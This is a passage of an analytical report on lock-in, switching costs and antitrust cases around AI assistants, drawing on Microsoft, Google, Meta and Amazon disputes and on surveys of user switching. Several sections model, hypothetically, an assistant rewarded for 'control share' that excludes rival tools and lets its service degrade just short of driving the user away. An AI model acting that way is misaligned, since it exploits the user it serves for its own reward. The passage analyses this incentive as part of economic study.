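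For an assistant, a second source would be another company's assistant that could read the same memory, instructions and permissions. An empowerment reward could favour a second source if it counted effects far enough into the future, since the designer's power grows when she can safely invest in new tools. The reasoning resembles Heitzig and Potham's proof that a robot can do at least as well by binding itself in advance. But a second source raises the score only if the assistant's model of the designer includes her fear of being trapped.

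### An assistant with no price to raise

A company wants to lock customers in so that it can profit from them later. An assistant rewarded for empowering the designer has no price to raise, and exploiting her would lower its score, so it has no reason to offer her a bargain first and take advantage of her afterwards.

The company that runs the assistant, however, can raise its price. If the assistant moves her files into its own storage and this adds 50 euros to the cost of leaving, the company can charge her 50 euros more a year, whatever it trained the assistant to do. An assistant that took the company's pricing into account, and counted money as a source of power, would have a reason to keep the cost of leaving low. The company would have to build in both features against its own commercial interest.

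The other results depend on the reward to different degrees:

| Result | Pure empowerment reward | Reward that includes control share |
|---|---|---|
| Early leads harden | Holds | Holds |
| Rivals close when people stop using them | Holds | Holds, and the assistant gains from it |
| Customers ignore the harm to each other | Holds, without any contracts | Holds |
| Tying drives out rivals | Only as a side effect of combining tools | Can be a goal |
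| The provider protects its first market | No motive | Can be a goal |
| The provider exploits locked-in customers | No motive | No motive unless helping is costly |

Early leads become entrenched under either reward because lock-in in Arthur's model doesn't depend on owners or prices. He assumes that the technologies are open to everyone and that nobody promotes them. Rivals that lose too many customers also close, whatever the customers' reasons for leaving. The independent invoicing firm in the tying example failed because it had 40 customers instead of 100, and it would also have failed if the other 60 had left because they had found something more helpful.

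An assistant that never exploits anyone may be harder to compete with than a greedy company. Klemperer (1987), in *Entry Deterrence in Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, showed that an established company's large customer base can keep newcomers out by leaving them too few customers. But a company that must charge everyone the same price often keeps it high to profit from its locked-in customers, which lets a newcomer undercut it among people who haven't chosen a provider yet. Economists call this the *fat-cat effect*, and it tends to shrink large market shares over time. Newcomers would lose that opening if the company selling the assistant also chose not to exploit locked-in customers through its prices.

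The problem of customers ignoring their effects on each other also remains, even without exclusive contracts. Suppose the accountant has 33 clients and needs 30 to pay the rent. Each client has an assistant rewarded only for that client's power. Four of these assistants take over their clients' tax returns, each correctly predicting that the loss of one client won't close the practice. The loss of all four does close it, and the other 29 clients lose their accountant too. Bystanders in Yang and colleagues' experiments lost power in a similar way, but here the people who lose power include the assistants' users. A reward based on all 33 clients' power could include this harm, but only with a model of the accountant's finances.

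For deliberate exclusion, however, the Chicago argument suits a pure empowerment reward better than it suits a company. An accountant who can do something the assistant can't adds to the designer's power, so the assistant gains from keeping the accountant available, just as the company in the example gained from a better add-on. Under this argument, the assistant has no such reason to keep an accountant who merely duplicates what it can do. The argument also fails when combining tools makes something new possible, as in the earlier example of absorbed tools.

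If the reward includes control share, the assistant again has the motives for tying and for protecting the first market. A popular invoicing program that might grow into a rival assistant then threatens its future reward, even if the program makes the designer more capable today. An assistant rewarded for its share has reason to win and keep the designer, but gains nothing by exploiting her. If the developer also subtracts the cost of computing from the reward, the assistant gains by doing less for her. It could then let its service deteriorate until she was almost ready to leave, just as the company in the two-year model raised its price.

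### Two forecasts for AI agents

All of this assumes that switching costs stay the same. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI agents to remove most of them. They argue that customers stay with banks, payroll systems and business software largely because of the work involved in moving, such as transferring records, updating recurring payments and telling everyone involved. An agent can do these tasks because there are clear tests of whether they succeeded, and it can run the old and new systems side by side until the new one is stable. In the two-year model, if agents cut the designer's switching cost from 150 euros to 10, her provider could charge her at most 10 euros above cost in the second year.

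Agents should also make *multi-homing*, the use of several competing providers at once, easier. Catalini and colleagues give the example of an agent that posts to several social networks and gathers the replies, so that its user can join a new network without leaving the old one. They expect lock-in to survive where customers can't take information with them, such as a history of interactions that has trained a better model, and where the people they deal with refuse to move.

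*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) is mainly about who stays responsible for work that passes through AI agents, but it also explains how the agents gain power over the companies whose services they use. The paper calls an AI system an *orchestrator* if the system interprets what a user wants and selects tools to achieve it. Open standards, such as the Model Context Protocol for connecting AI systems to software, specify how an orchestrator calls a tool, but not which tool it picks, how often it does so, or when it substitutes one of its own.

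An orchestrator also gains power by learning what the user is trying to do. When the designer used her invoicing program directly, its maker could see which features she tried and where she gave up. When she works through the assistant, the program receives only an instruction to create an invoice. The assistant's maker sees that she was worried about a client who pays late, which reminder she rejected, and what finally satisfied her. The more of this information goes to the orchestrator instead of the toolmaker, the more easily the orchestrator can demote the tool, replace it or build its own version. Hydari and Muzaffar expect the effect to be weaker where the toolmaker keeps a direct relationship with the user.

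The two forecasts largely agree about the tools. Catalini and colleagues also write that whoever controls the last interface a person sees will control the economic value. If both are right, the designer could change invoicing programs every month with almost no switching costs, provided she did it through her assistant. She would have more redundancy among her tools but still depend on one provider to use them. The number of services available to her would be high even as the assistant's control share approached 100 percent.

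They differ on how hard it is to leave the assistant itself. By the logic of Catalini and colleagues, a new assistant could handle the move from the old one by copying the designer's files and reconnecting her accounts. Hydari and Muzaffar's concept of *rule debt* gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. Rule debt builds up when an organisation's decision rules move out of its formal systems and into informal instructions to an AI. The designer may have told her assistant over many months to chase late payers after 14 days, to be patient with one old client, and never to accept a certain contract clause. If nobody has kept a list of these rules, she may notice that one is missing only when the new assistant breaks it.

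Hydari and Muzaffar's theory predicts that work will stay with an accountable professional or organisation when its results are expensive to check or when responsibility for them can't pass to someone else. Their clearest example is a company audit, where an AI system can retrieve invoices and flag anomalies but an auditor still has to sign the conclusion. By the same reasoning, the designer's accountant might still sign the accounts but lose the work of sorting receipts, which would be a serious loss if they relied on the income from it.

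Neither paper tests its forecast against data on people who have tried to leave an assistant. Catalini and colleagues do identify a legal question that affects switching. If the law treats an agent as the user it acts for, providers will have to let it in, and switching becomes easy, but if the law treats it as automated traffic, they can turn it away. The designer's new assistant would need that access to read what the old one has stored about her, and the old provider would decide whether to grant it.

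## Competition cases: how dominant providers displaced alternatives

The maker of the designer's assistant has a lot of control over how easily she can stop using it. Competition cases record what dominant companies did with similar power over browsers, search engines and shopping sites. Courts and regulators can make companies hand over emails, contracts and usage data, so the case records show motives and methods that outsiders rarely see.

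The companies were pursuing profit, so their conduct is only an analogy for how an assistant rewarded for empowering a person might behave. The sample is also skewed, because a company that displaces its rivals just by being better breaks no law, and few such cases end up in court.

### Microsoft and the programs that made Windows easier to leave

In the 1990s, people bought Windows largely because most programs ran on it, and developers wrote for Windows because most people had it. Netscape's browser, Navigator, threatened to break this cycle because developers could write programs that relied on functions in the browser instead of Windows, and those programs would run on any computer with the browser. Sun Microsystems' Java offered something similar, and in 1995 Netscape agreed to include it with every copy of Navigator. Neither product could replace Windows, but both threatened Microsoft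 because they could make Windows easy to replace, which is the motive for exclusion that Carlton and Waldman described.

The US government and a group of states sued in 1998. A federal appeals court in Washington went through Microsoft's conduct item by item in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). Browsers reached people mainly through PC makers, who installed them, and internet providers, who bundled them with their own software. Microsoft closed off most of both routes:

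- Its Windows licences barred PC makers from removing the icon for its own browser, Internet Explorer. They could still add Navigator, but many didn't, because novices who saw two browser icons would phone to ask which one to use, and support calls are expensive.
- It built Internet Explorer into Windows 98 in such a way that deleting the browser's files would cripple the system, and took it off the list of programs that users could remove.
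- It signed exclusive deals with 14 of the 15 largest internet providers in North America. Under one of them, AOL could supply a different browser to no more than 15 percent of its subscribers.

The problem with the two icons resembles the problem with the overlong menu in Heitzig and Potham's measure of power. The mere presence of a second browser was a drawback, so once Microsoft had made its own browser permanent, PC makers had their own reasons to leave out another.

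Microsoft's internal messages were some of the strongest evidence. In 1997, when many people doubted that Apple would survive, Microsoft threatened to stop making Office for Apple's computers. Someone at Microsoft proposed in one message to "use Office as a club". Within a month of a call from Bill Gates, Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer its default browser. Microsoft also gave Java developers tools that seemed to produce programs for any system, but the programs ran only on Windows. In another internal message, someone suggested quietly increasing the tools' share and assuming that developers would never realise their programs were limited to Windows.

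#### Where the court drew the line

Microsoft argued that much of this was ordinary competition with a good product, and for some of it the court agreed.

| What Microsoft did | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gave Internet Explorer away, and even paid internet providers to sign up users | Lawful | An attractive price is normal competition |
| Made a version of Java that was incompatible with Sun's but ran faster on Windows | Lawful | It was a real improvement |
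| Ignored the user's choice of browser in a few situations | No liability | Microsoft gave technical reasons, and the government didn't rebut them |
| Stopped PC makers from removing the browser's icon | Unlawful | It kept rivals out without improving anything |
| Mixed the browser's code with that of Windows | Unlawful | Microsoft showed no specific benefit |
| Misled developers about its Java tools | Unlawful | Microsoft offered no justification |

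The third row matters most for assistants. Overriding someone's choice of browser harmed rivals, but it was excused because the provider gave a technical reason that nobody rebutted. An assistant that took over the functions of the designer's tools could usually cite a benefit too, such as rescheduling her deadlines automatically.

The trial judge had found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would have brought real competition if Microsoft had left them alone. The appeals court still upheld liability, asking only whether the two products were plausible threats and whether conduct like Microsoft's could help preserve a monopoly. It reasoned that a stricter test would encourage monopolists to act against rivals even earlier. The case is therefore good evidence of what Microsoft did to its rivals, but it doesn't establish how much choice people would otherwise have had. The same problem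 arises in measuring how an assistant has affected the designer's fallback power.

The appeals court did not uphold other parts of the original judgment. It reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, because the government had neither defined that market nor shown that newcomers would struggle to enter it. It sent the tying claim back so that harms and benefits could be weighed more fully. It also cancelled an order to split the company in two, partly because the trial judge had refused to hear evidence about remedies and had given secret interviews to journalists. A new judgment followed in November 2002, and the appeals court affirmed it in June 2004, according to Microsoft's *Legal Newsroom Archive*.

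### Google and the price of being the default

Google kept its rivals away from users mostly by paying to be the default search engine. Most people use whatever search engine their browser or phone offers, and many don't know they can change it. By 2021, Google was paying browser companies, phone makers and mobile carriers 26.3 billion dollars a year for exclusive default status, almost four times its other search costs combined. These figures are in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), which is one side's argument but takes its facts from the trial judge's findings.

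Google's first licence with Apple let Apple offer other search engines. In 2005, Google worried that Yahoo might take its place and began giving Apple a share of its advertising revenue in return for exclusivity. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 to be free to choose another default and still receive a share, and Google refused. Makers of Android phones got Google's app store for free if they put its search box on the home screen and installed its browser. They could add rival browsers and search boxes, but only Samsung did, because phone makers thought duplicate apps made a phone worse.

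The defaults also affected quality. A search engine improves by recording what people search for and which results they pick, so more users bring better results. Better results attract more users and more advertising revenue, which pays for more defaults. This is an example of Arthur's increasing returns, except that Google bought its early lead again each time a contract expired. Google handled 80 percent of US searches in 2009 and nearly 90 percent in 2020, when Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6 percent. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements beside the results, and found that the contracts had closed off about half the search market.

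Internal messages are a less complete source in the Google case than in the Microsoft case. The U.S. Department of Justice cites findings that Google systematically destroyed employees' chats, including for several years after it had a legal duty to keep them, and trained staff not to create "bad" evidence. The evidence from contracts, payments and data on how people search doesn't depend on what employees chose to write down.

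#### The best search engine

Google's defence is that people and phone makers choose it because it is better. In its appeal it argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. Even its critics accept part of this. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, writes that Google originally captured the market by making a superior tool. (Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.)

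Mehta's ruling is compatible with that history, because it concerns how Google kept its position. But after a decade of exclusive contracts, it is hard to separate Google's quality from the contracts' effects. If rivals lack the data they need to improve, Google's search engine will be better partly because of the contracts, and users who say they prefer it will mean it. Similarly, after three years the designer might sincerely find her accountant worse than her assistant, when the accountant has had no recent work from her to learn from.

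#### How the ruling reaches chatbots

The remedies extend to products that were not on trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google* reports that the court banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google must also share some of its search index and user data with rivals, and supply them with search results. Generative AI companies that plan to compete with search engines can benefit too. The judge saw generative AI products as a potential threat to Google and wanted to prevent Google from repeating its conduct. The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) objects that the remedies regulate AI markets that the trial never examined.

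The judge let Google keep paying to be the default, as long as the contracts aren't exclusive, because banning the payments could harm Apple and others who receive them. The judge acknowledged that this gives partners a reason to stay with Google, since it can pay the most.

The final judgment, dated 5 December 2025, lasts six years, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*. A year later, it is still under appeal. Google wants the whole verdict overturned, while the federal government and the states want the payments banned. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear them as soon as 9 December 2026. They are still arguing in the trial court about how to carry out the remedies.

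### Google Shopping and the fourth page of results

The closest parallel to an assistant that routes requests is a European case against Google. Price-comparison sites, which show what different shops charge for the same product, depended on Google's search engine for much of their traffic, and Google ran a competing comparison service. In June 2017 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, decided that Google had abused its dominance in search by favouring its own service, and fined it 2.42 billion euros.

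Google placed its own service in a prominent box at or near the top of the page. Its ranking rules pushed rival services down but didn't apply to Google's own service. According to the Commission, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on page four.

The Commission used three kinds of evidence:

- **Internal documents.** Google's first comparison service, Froogle, had done badly without special treatment. A 2006 document said that it "simply doesn't work".
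- **Before-and-after data.** After the demotions, traffic to certain rivals suddenly fell by 85 percent in the United Kingdom, 80 percent in France and up to 92 percent in Germany. Traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom over the period of the abuse.
- **Experiments.** The top result gets the most clicks, but that could be because it is the most relevant. Moving the same result from first place to third cut its clicks by about half, so the position itself has a large effect.

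The experiments matter because traffic figures alone can't show whether a rival lost visitors because they no longer wanted it or because they no longer saw it. Song and colleagues had a similar reason for rotating the lists they gave AI agents.

Google argued that its product boxes were an improvement that helped shoppers. The EU's General Court largely rejected its appeal in 2021. The court said the boxes might well have been useful, but Google hadn't shown that their benefits outweighed the harm of treating rivals differently. It overturned the part of the Commission's decision about effects on the general search market, because the Commission hadn't shown that those effects were more than speculative. The EU's highest court dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024.

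In Hydari and Muzaffar's terms, Google was the orchestrator and the comparison sites were the tools. Shoppers could still reach those sites by typing in their addresses or scrolling to page four of Google's results. An assistant can leave out a rival without demoting it, because it often gives a single answer or picks a supplier itself. If the designer asks it to find someone to check a contract and it does the job itself, she won't see her friend's name in any list of results.

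An assistant would have a motive like Google's if its reward included control share.

### Disputes over access for AI assistants

In the newest disputes, the excluded products are AI assistants. This directly affects the designer's fallback power, because a rival assistant is of little use to her if it can't reach the services she uses for work.

#### Meta and WhatsApp

In 2025, Meta changed the terms for businesses that use WhatsApp. EU regulators were concerned that the new terms kept other companies' AI assistants off the service and left users with only Meta's. When they objected, Meta offered rivals access for a fee, which the European Commission believed they couldn't afford (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier access while the investigation continues.

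Meta mainly argues that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for, not that its own chatbot is better. The cost argument is fair, but it doesn't explain the original ban. Meta also argued that assistants didn't need WhatsApp and strained its systems. The Commission rejected both of these arguments in its full decision, published in October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

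The order is temporary and can last until June 2029. Meta said it would appeal, and the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law. It acted early because it feared that rivals would leave the market before the investigation finished. The D.C. Circuit noted the same problem in 2001, saying that the six years since Microsoft's first disputed conduct were like an eternity in the computer industry.

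#### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow this. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity went ahead and declined to add labels that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant's visits. Amazon sued in November 2025 under a law against computer hacking.

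Amazon and Perplexity give different motives for Amazon's lawsuit. Amazon sued over unauthorised access. The trial judge found strong evidence of this and banned Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026. Perplexity said Amazon wanted to suppress a rival AI product that threatened its income from advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Both could be true, but no court has ruled on the motive because this isn't a competition case.

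On 4 August 2026, an appeals court lifted the ban. It held that when someone sends the assistant to Amazon, that person, not Perplexity, is accessing Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The court left that ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

This partly answers Catalini and colleagues' question about whether the law treats an agent as the user it acts for. If other courts adopt the reasoning, the designer's new assistant could log in to her old one's website and collect her records. But the court found only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two hacking laws, and the case continues. The ruling doesn't require Amazon to make its site usable by assistants, so the company could still try to block them technically.

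#### Assistants on Android phones

On 16 July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android as its own assistant, Gemini. People will be able to wake their preferred assistant by voice and have it carry out tasks in their apps (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). About 60 percent of smartphones in the EU run Android, according to TechSpot's *The EU is forcing Google to give rival AI assistants the same* (2026).

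The order comes under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms in advance, so the Commission didn't have to prove that Google had forced any competitor out of the market. Google objects that such deep access bypasses the phone's safeguards and puts users at risk. This objection deserves more weight than most of Microsoft's justifications did, since an assistant that can act in any app can do a lot of damage if someone hijacks it. But Gemini has the same access, so the objection is about whether Google can trust other developers with it.

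Google has until July 2027 to make the changes, according to Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*, so there are no results yet.

### What the remedies achieved

US courts have been reluctant to break companies up. An appeals court overturned the order to split Microsoft, and Mehta declined to make Google sell Chrome. In September 2026 another judge, who had found that Google also broke the law in its advertising businesses, refused to order their sale. Vaheesan argues that this leaves Google with the tools it used to exclude rivals. Courts and regulators have mainly tried to change how the companies behave, with mixed results.

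#### Choice screens

A choice screen asks people to pick a product instead of giving them a default. Microsoft agreed in 2009 to show one for browsers to Windows users in Europe. Internet Explorer's share fell over the following years, but Google's Chrome was also growing quickly in countries without the screen, so the fall is weak evidence of the screen's effect. The case is better evidence about enforcement. Microsoft left the screen out of a Windows update for 14 months, and about 15 million people never saw it. The European Commission fined the company 561 million euros for this in 2013.

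Google began showing a choice screen for search engines on new Android phones in Europe in 2020, after a separate EU case. Google still handled around nine in ten European searches several years later. Either most people really prefer Google, or the screen came too late to undo their habits and its advantage in data. (A field experiment on search defaults helps to separate these explanations.)

A screen offering a choice of assistants would help the designer most at the beginning, because after a year the alternatives would lack the information about her clients that her current assistant had gathered.

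#### Equal treatment and interoperability

After the Shopping decision, Google let rival comparison services bid for places in the box at the top of the page. This made them visible again, but some complained that they now had to pay Google for traffic that had once been free. Similarly, an accountant who could get clients only by paying an AI assistant's developer for referrals would stay in business but be less independent than before.

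The 2002 judgment allowed PC makers to hide Internet Explorer and promote rival browsers. It also required Microsoft to disclose technical information for *interoperability*, so that other companies' software could work with Windows. Microsoft was so slow to produce usable documentation that the court extended part of the judgment, which expired in 2011 instead of 2007. By then Netscape's browser was gone, but its successor, Firefox, had done well and Google had launched Chrome. A popular argument holds that the case helped such companies grow by making Microsoft more cautious. This is plausible but hard to test, because we can't observe how they would have done without the case, just as the court couldn't reconstruct what Navigator would have become.

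#### Moving the data

The US remedy against Google requires it to share search data with rival companies, which may help them build better products, but doesn't give individual users a way to take their own history elsewhere. Since 2018, EU law has let people obtain the personal data they have given a company in a form that software can read, and have it sent directly to another provider where that is technically feasible. The Digital Markets Act also requires the largest platforms to provide continuous access. There is little evidence so far that either right has led many people to switch providers.

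A portable copy of an assistant's data would also be incomplete. Under guidance from EU data protection authorities, the 2018 right covers what a person provided and what the service observed them doing, but not what the company inferred from that data. The designer could take her invoices, her instructions and perhaps a log of her requests. If the old assistant had inferred which clients tend to pay late, the new one would have to work that out again.

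## How easily people leave an AI assistant

A right to move data helps only people who want to leave and actually do so. Surveys, interviews, a field experiment and the sudden withdrawal of popular models give some idea of how many do. This evidence is again only an analogy for an assistant rewarded for empowering people, but users would probably be just as forgetful and attached to their habits whatever the assistant was rewarded for.

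### Trying a second assistant and relying on it

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 percent gave different kinds of task to different assistants. (Zou works for Profound, a company that sells businesses information about how AI assistants present them.)

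| Assistant | Used it in the past month | Main assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% |
| Grok | 20% | 2% |

An earlier survey seems to show that people are much less tied to one assistant. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found that respondents had used an average of 2.83 assistants in the previous six months, and that only 17.6 percent had used just one. They conclude that switching costs are negligible, since a user can open another browser tab.

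Awan and colleagues' sample partly explains the difference. They recruited mainly through online communities interested in technology, about four in five respondents used AI daily, and the average comes from only 170 people. But the main reason is that the surveys counted different things, and people try several assistants but rely on one or two. Zou's figures for past-month use add up to about 2.9 assistants per person, slightly more than Awan and colleagues found. When Zou counted only assistants that people named as their main one for some kind of task, the average was between 1.4 and 1.6 in every age group.

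The designer might well ask a second assistant a question now and then. That gives her some backup for questions, but not for chasing a late payment, which an assistant can't do without her records.

Relying on one assistant doesn't prove that a person is locked in, because she may think it is the best. Zou acknowledges that the survey can't separate a good fit from habit, although respondents rated how much each mattered to their choice. People who mainly used Claude gave habit the lowest rating of any group, 3.3 out of 5, and people who mainly used Gemini gave the difficulty of switching the lowest rating of any group, 2.9. The differences between groups are modest, and people may not know how much habit affects them.

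Awan and colleagues also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. About 44 percent would keep their plan, 22 percent would move to a cheaper one, 20 percent would switch to a competitor and 14 percent would stop using AI tools. If they all did as they said, revenue from the group would fall by about 24 percent, even counting those who downgraded as still paying the old price. But people can say in a survey that they would leave without having to do it.

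### Explaining everything again

A user can easily open a second AI assistant, but it starts with no information about them. For *One Is Not Enough* (2026), Pyo, Lee and colleagues asked ten people aged 23 to 29 to keep a diary of their AI use for four days, then interviewed them. All ten regularly used at least two assistants and had a main one. Four sometimes stayed with a familiar assistant because they felt that any improvement from switching wouldn't justify the trouble of explaining their background again.

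One of the four, a wildlife photographer, said that Gemini knew he was crazy about birds. He thought he could spend a whole day teaching Claude the same things, but found the idea "just too annoying". A computer science student switched as soon as another model scored higher on technical tests. A likely reason is that a programmer's files contain much of what a new assistant needs, while the photographer's preferences were mostly in his old chats. If so, the designer could make leaving easier by keeping her client notes and instructions in her own documents.

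Some users of AI companions find it hard to leave even if they can copy their records. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing the companion felt unbearable. Another copied old conversations to a new account to continue with the same characters. A third could have recreated a character on another service, but felt that it wouldn't be the same companion.

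These posts show how attachment can tie a person to one company, but not how often it does, because the researchers searched for words associated with attachment and overuse. Nobody checked the posters' ages. Attachment would also matter less for the designer, who uses an assistant to send invoices, than for someone who treats one as a friend, since a different assistant could send the same invoices.

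### Paying Google users to try Bing

People may stay with a product because they prefer it, because they forget to change it, or because they have never tried anything else. Surveys and interviews can't easily separate these reasons. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did, with 1,461 people who searched the web on desktop computers. About 96 percent of them used Google. For two months after the experiment began, a browser extension recorded which search engine they used.

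The researchers assigned the Google users at random to four main groups:

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine people wanted and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | Offered money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked the same question | 22% |
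| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then gave no reminder | 40% |

The active choice removed the effort of switching and the chance of forgetting to switch. Only 1.2 percent of Google users chose Bing, so habit and effort were keeping few people on Google who already preferred Bing.

The switch bonus gave people experience with Bing by paying them $10 to use it for two weeks. Of those who accepted, 33 percent chose to keep Bing afterwards, although they could return to Google with the researchers' help. In a later survey of people who had kept Bing, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it. Many people had therefore preferred Google partly because they didn't know what Bing was like.

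The default change showed the effect of inattention. Of the people still using Bing two months later, 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, and 38 percent said they wanted to keep it. The gap between 40 and 22 percent in the table overstates this effect, because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one. Among those who accepted, Bing's share at the end was 46 percent after the two-day offer and 35 percent after the two-week offer. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to all the results and estimated that 34 percent of users never pay attention to the choice, and that switching takes negligible effort.

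An offer of $1 gave Bing 31 percent of searches during the two weeks. Its share was 64 percent with $10 and still only 74 percent with $25. Many people were nearly indifferent between the two search engines, but a sizeable minority strongly preferred Google.

#### What would change the market

These results help explain why Google kept about nine in ten European searches after it introduced a choice screen. People who have used only Google tend to choose it. In simulations based on the experiment, a choice screen on Google's Chrome browser raised Bing's share by 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default on every browser raised it by 39 points, but left so many people with an engine they liked less that the average user lost the equivalent of $73 a year.

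A better option was to start everyone on Bing and show the choice screen later. This lowered Google's share by 15 points and left users about as well off as before. Sharing Google's search data with Bing had little effect, which is discouraging for the US remedy that requires such sharing. Allcott and colleagues call that part of their analysis more speculative. (Some of them have worked for Microsoft's research division, and one has consulted for Google in litigation.)

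For assistants, a delayed choice would mean letting people try a rival for a few weeks before asking them to decide. Zou's survey is weak evidence that experience matters here too. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41 percent ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users. The gap for ChatGPT was 24 points. But people who already trust an assistant are more likely to start using it, so the survey can't show that use creates trust.

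Leaving an assistant is probably harder than the search experiment suggests. Someone who switches from Google to Bing leaves little behind, but the designer would leave behind months of instructions and client history.

#### When the assistant gains from a closed exit

In the earlier example of the closed exit, the designer had a 10 percent chance of leaving each month, so the assistant earned more reward over a year by preventing her from moving to a weaker rival. If that chance were below about 1.5 percent, the assistant would earn more by leaving the exit open. When users rarely leave, the assistant therefore has less reason to exclude rivals deliberately. But the accountant can still be neglected, and the assistant's maker can raise the price more easily.

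#### An experiment on giving up AI

Nobody appears to have repeated the search experiment with AI assistants. The closest equivalent is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. It tests giving up AI rather than switching providers, because software blocked more than 30 assistants, including the other well-known ones.

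Two weeks after the experiment, people in the longer group reported using AI less than people in the other group. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the two groups' usage didn't differ significantly. Most people seem to have roughly returned to their old habits.

The longer break also didn't significantly change the hours people reported working. That is weak evidence about fallback power, because someone can work the same hours and finish less. Everyone in the study had also been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study probably excluded the people who depended on AI most.

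### When a model disappears

Sometimes a provider or a government removes a model, and users have to find something else. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that access ended late on 12 June. Steptoe, a law firm, reported that Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked model use on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. The table shows some companies' weekly shares of the text sent to models, measured in tokens.

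| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |

According to the analysis, Z.ai, a Chinese company, took most of what Anthropic lost. This is possible, but Z.ai might have gained as much without the withdrawal, because on 16 June it released a new model, GLM-5.2, at about a tenth of Fable's price. MiniMax lost more of its share than Anthropic over the same two weeks, although nobody had withdrawn its models. Anthropic also had more traffic in the last week of June (about 5.6 trillion tokens) than in the week before Fable's release (about 4.6 trillion). Weekly totals can't show which customers moved or where they went.

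Data on business customers show no mass departure from Anthropic. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, publishes the share of firms that pay each AI provider. Anthropic's share was 34.4 percent in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), 43.5 percent in July, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, and 43.8 percent in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Ramp counts a firm as a customer however little it spends, so these figures could miss firms that moved part of their work elsewhere. The press report *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* attributes a dip in Anthropic's revenue growth in June largely to the restrictions, and adds that growth has since recovered.

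None of this is a good test of lock-in. Fable had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's less powerful models remained available, so customers could lose Fable without leaving Anthropic. Even a month after its return, Fable accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's data bought from Anthropic.

Anthropic's next decision is better evidence that rivals can protect customers who never use their products. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable from its subscriptions and charge for it by usage, but on 20 July it instead included the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026) argues in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had made the original plan untenable. If so, Anthropic's subscribers benefited from being able to leave.

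#### Attachment to one model

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o off the standard menu. Many users objected, including some who had become attached to GPT-4o's personality, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users. One Reddit user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study compared the update to an unwanted breakup.

Only OpenAI could provide the model these users wanted, so moving to another company wouldn't have helped them. Their best hope was to persuade OpenAI to reverse its decision. The protests show that some people cared a great deal, but they don't show how many left or which assistants those who left chose instead.

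#### Outages and bans

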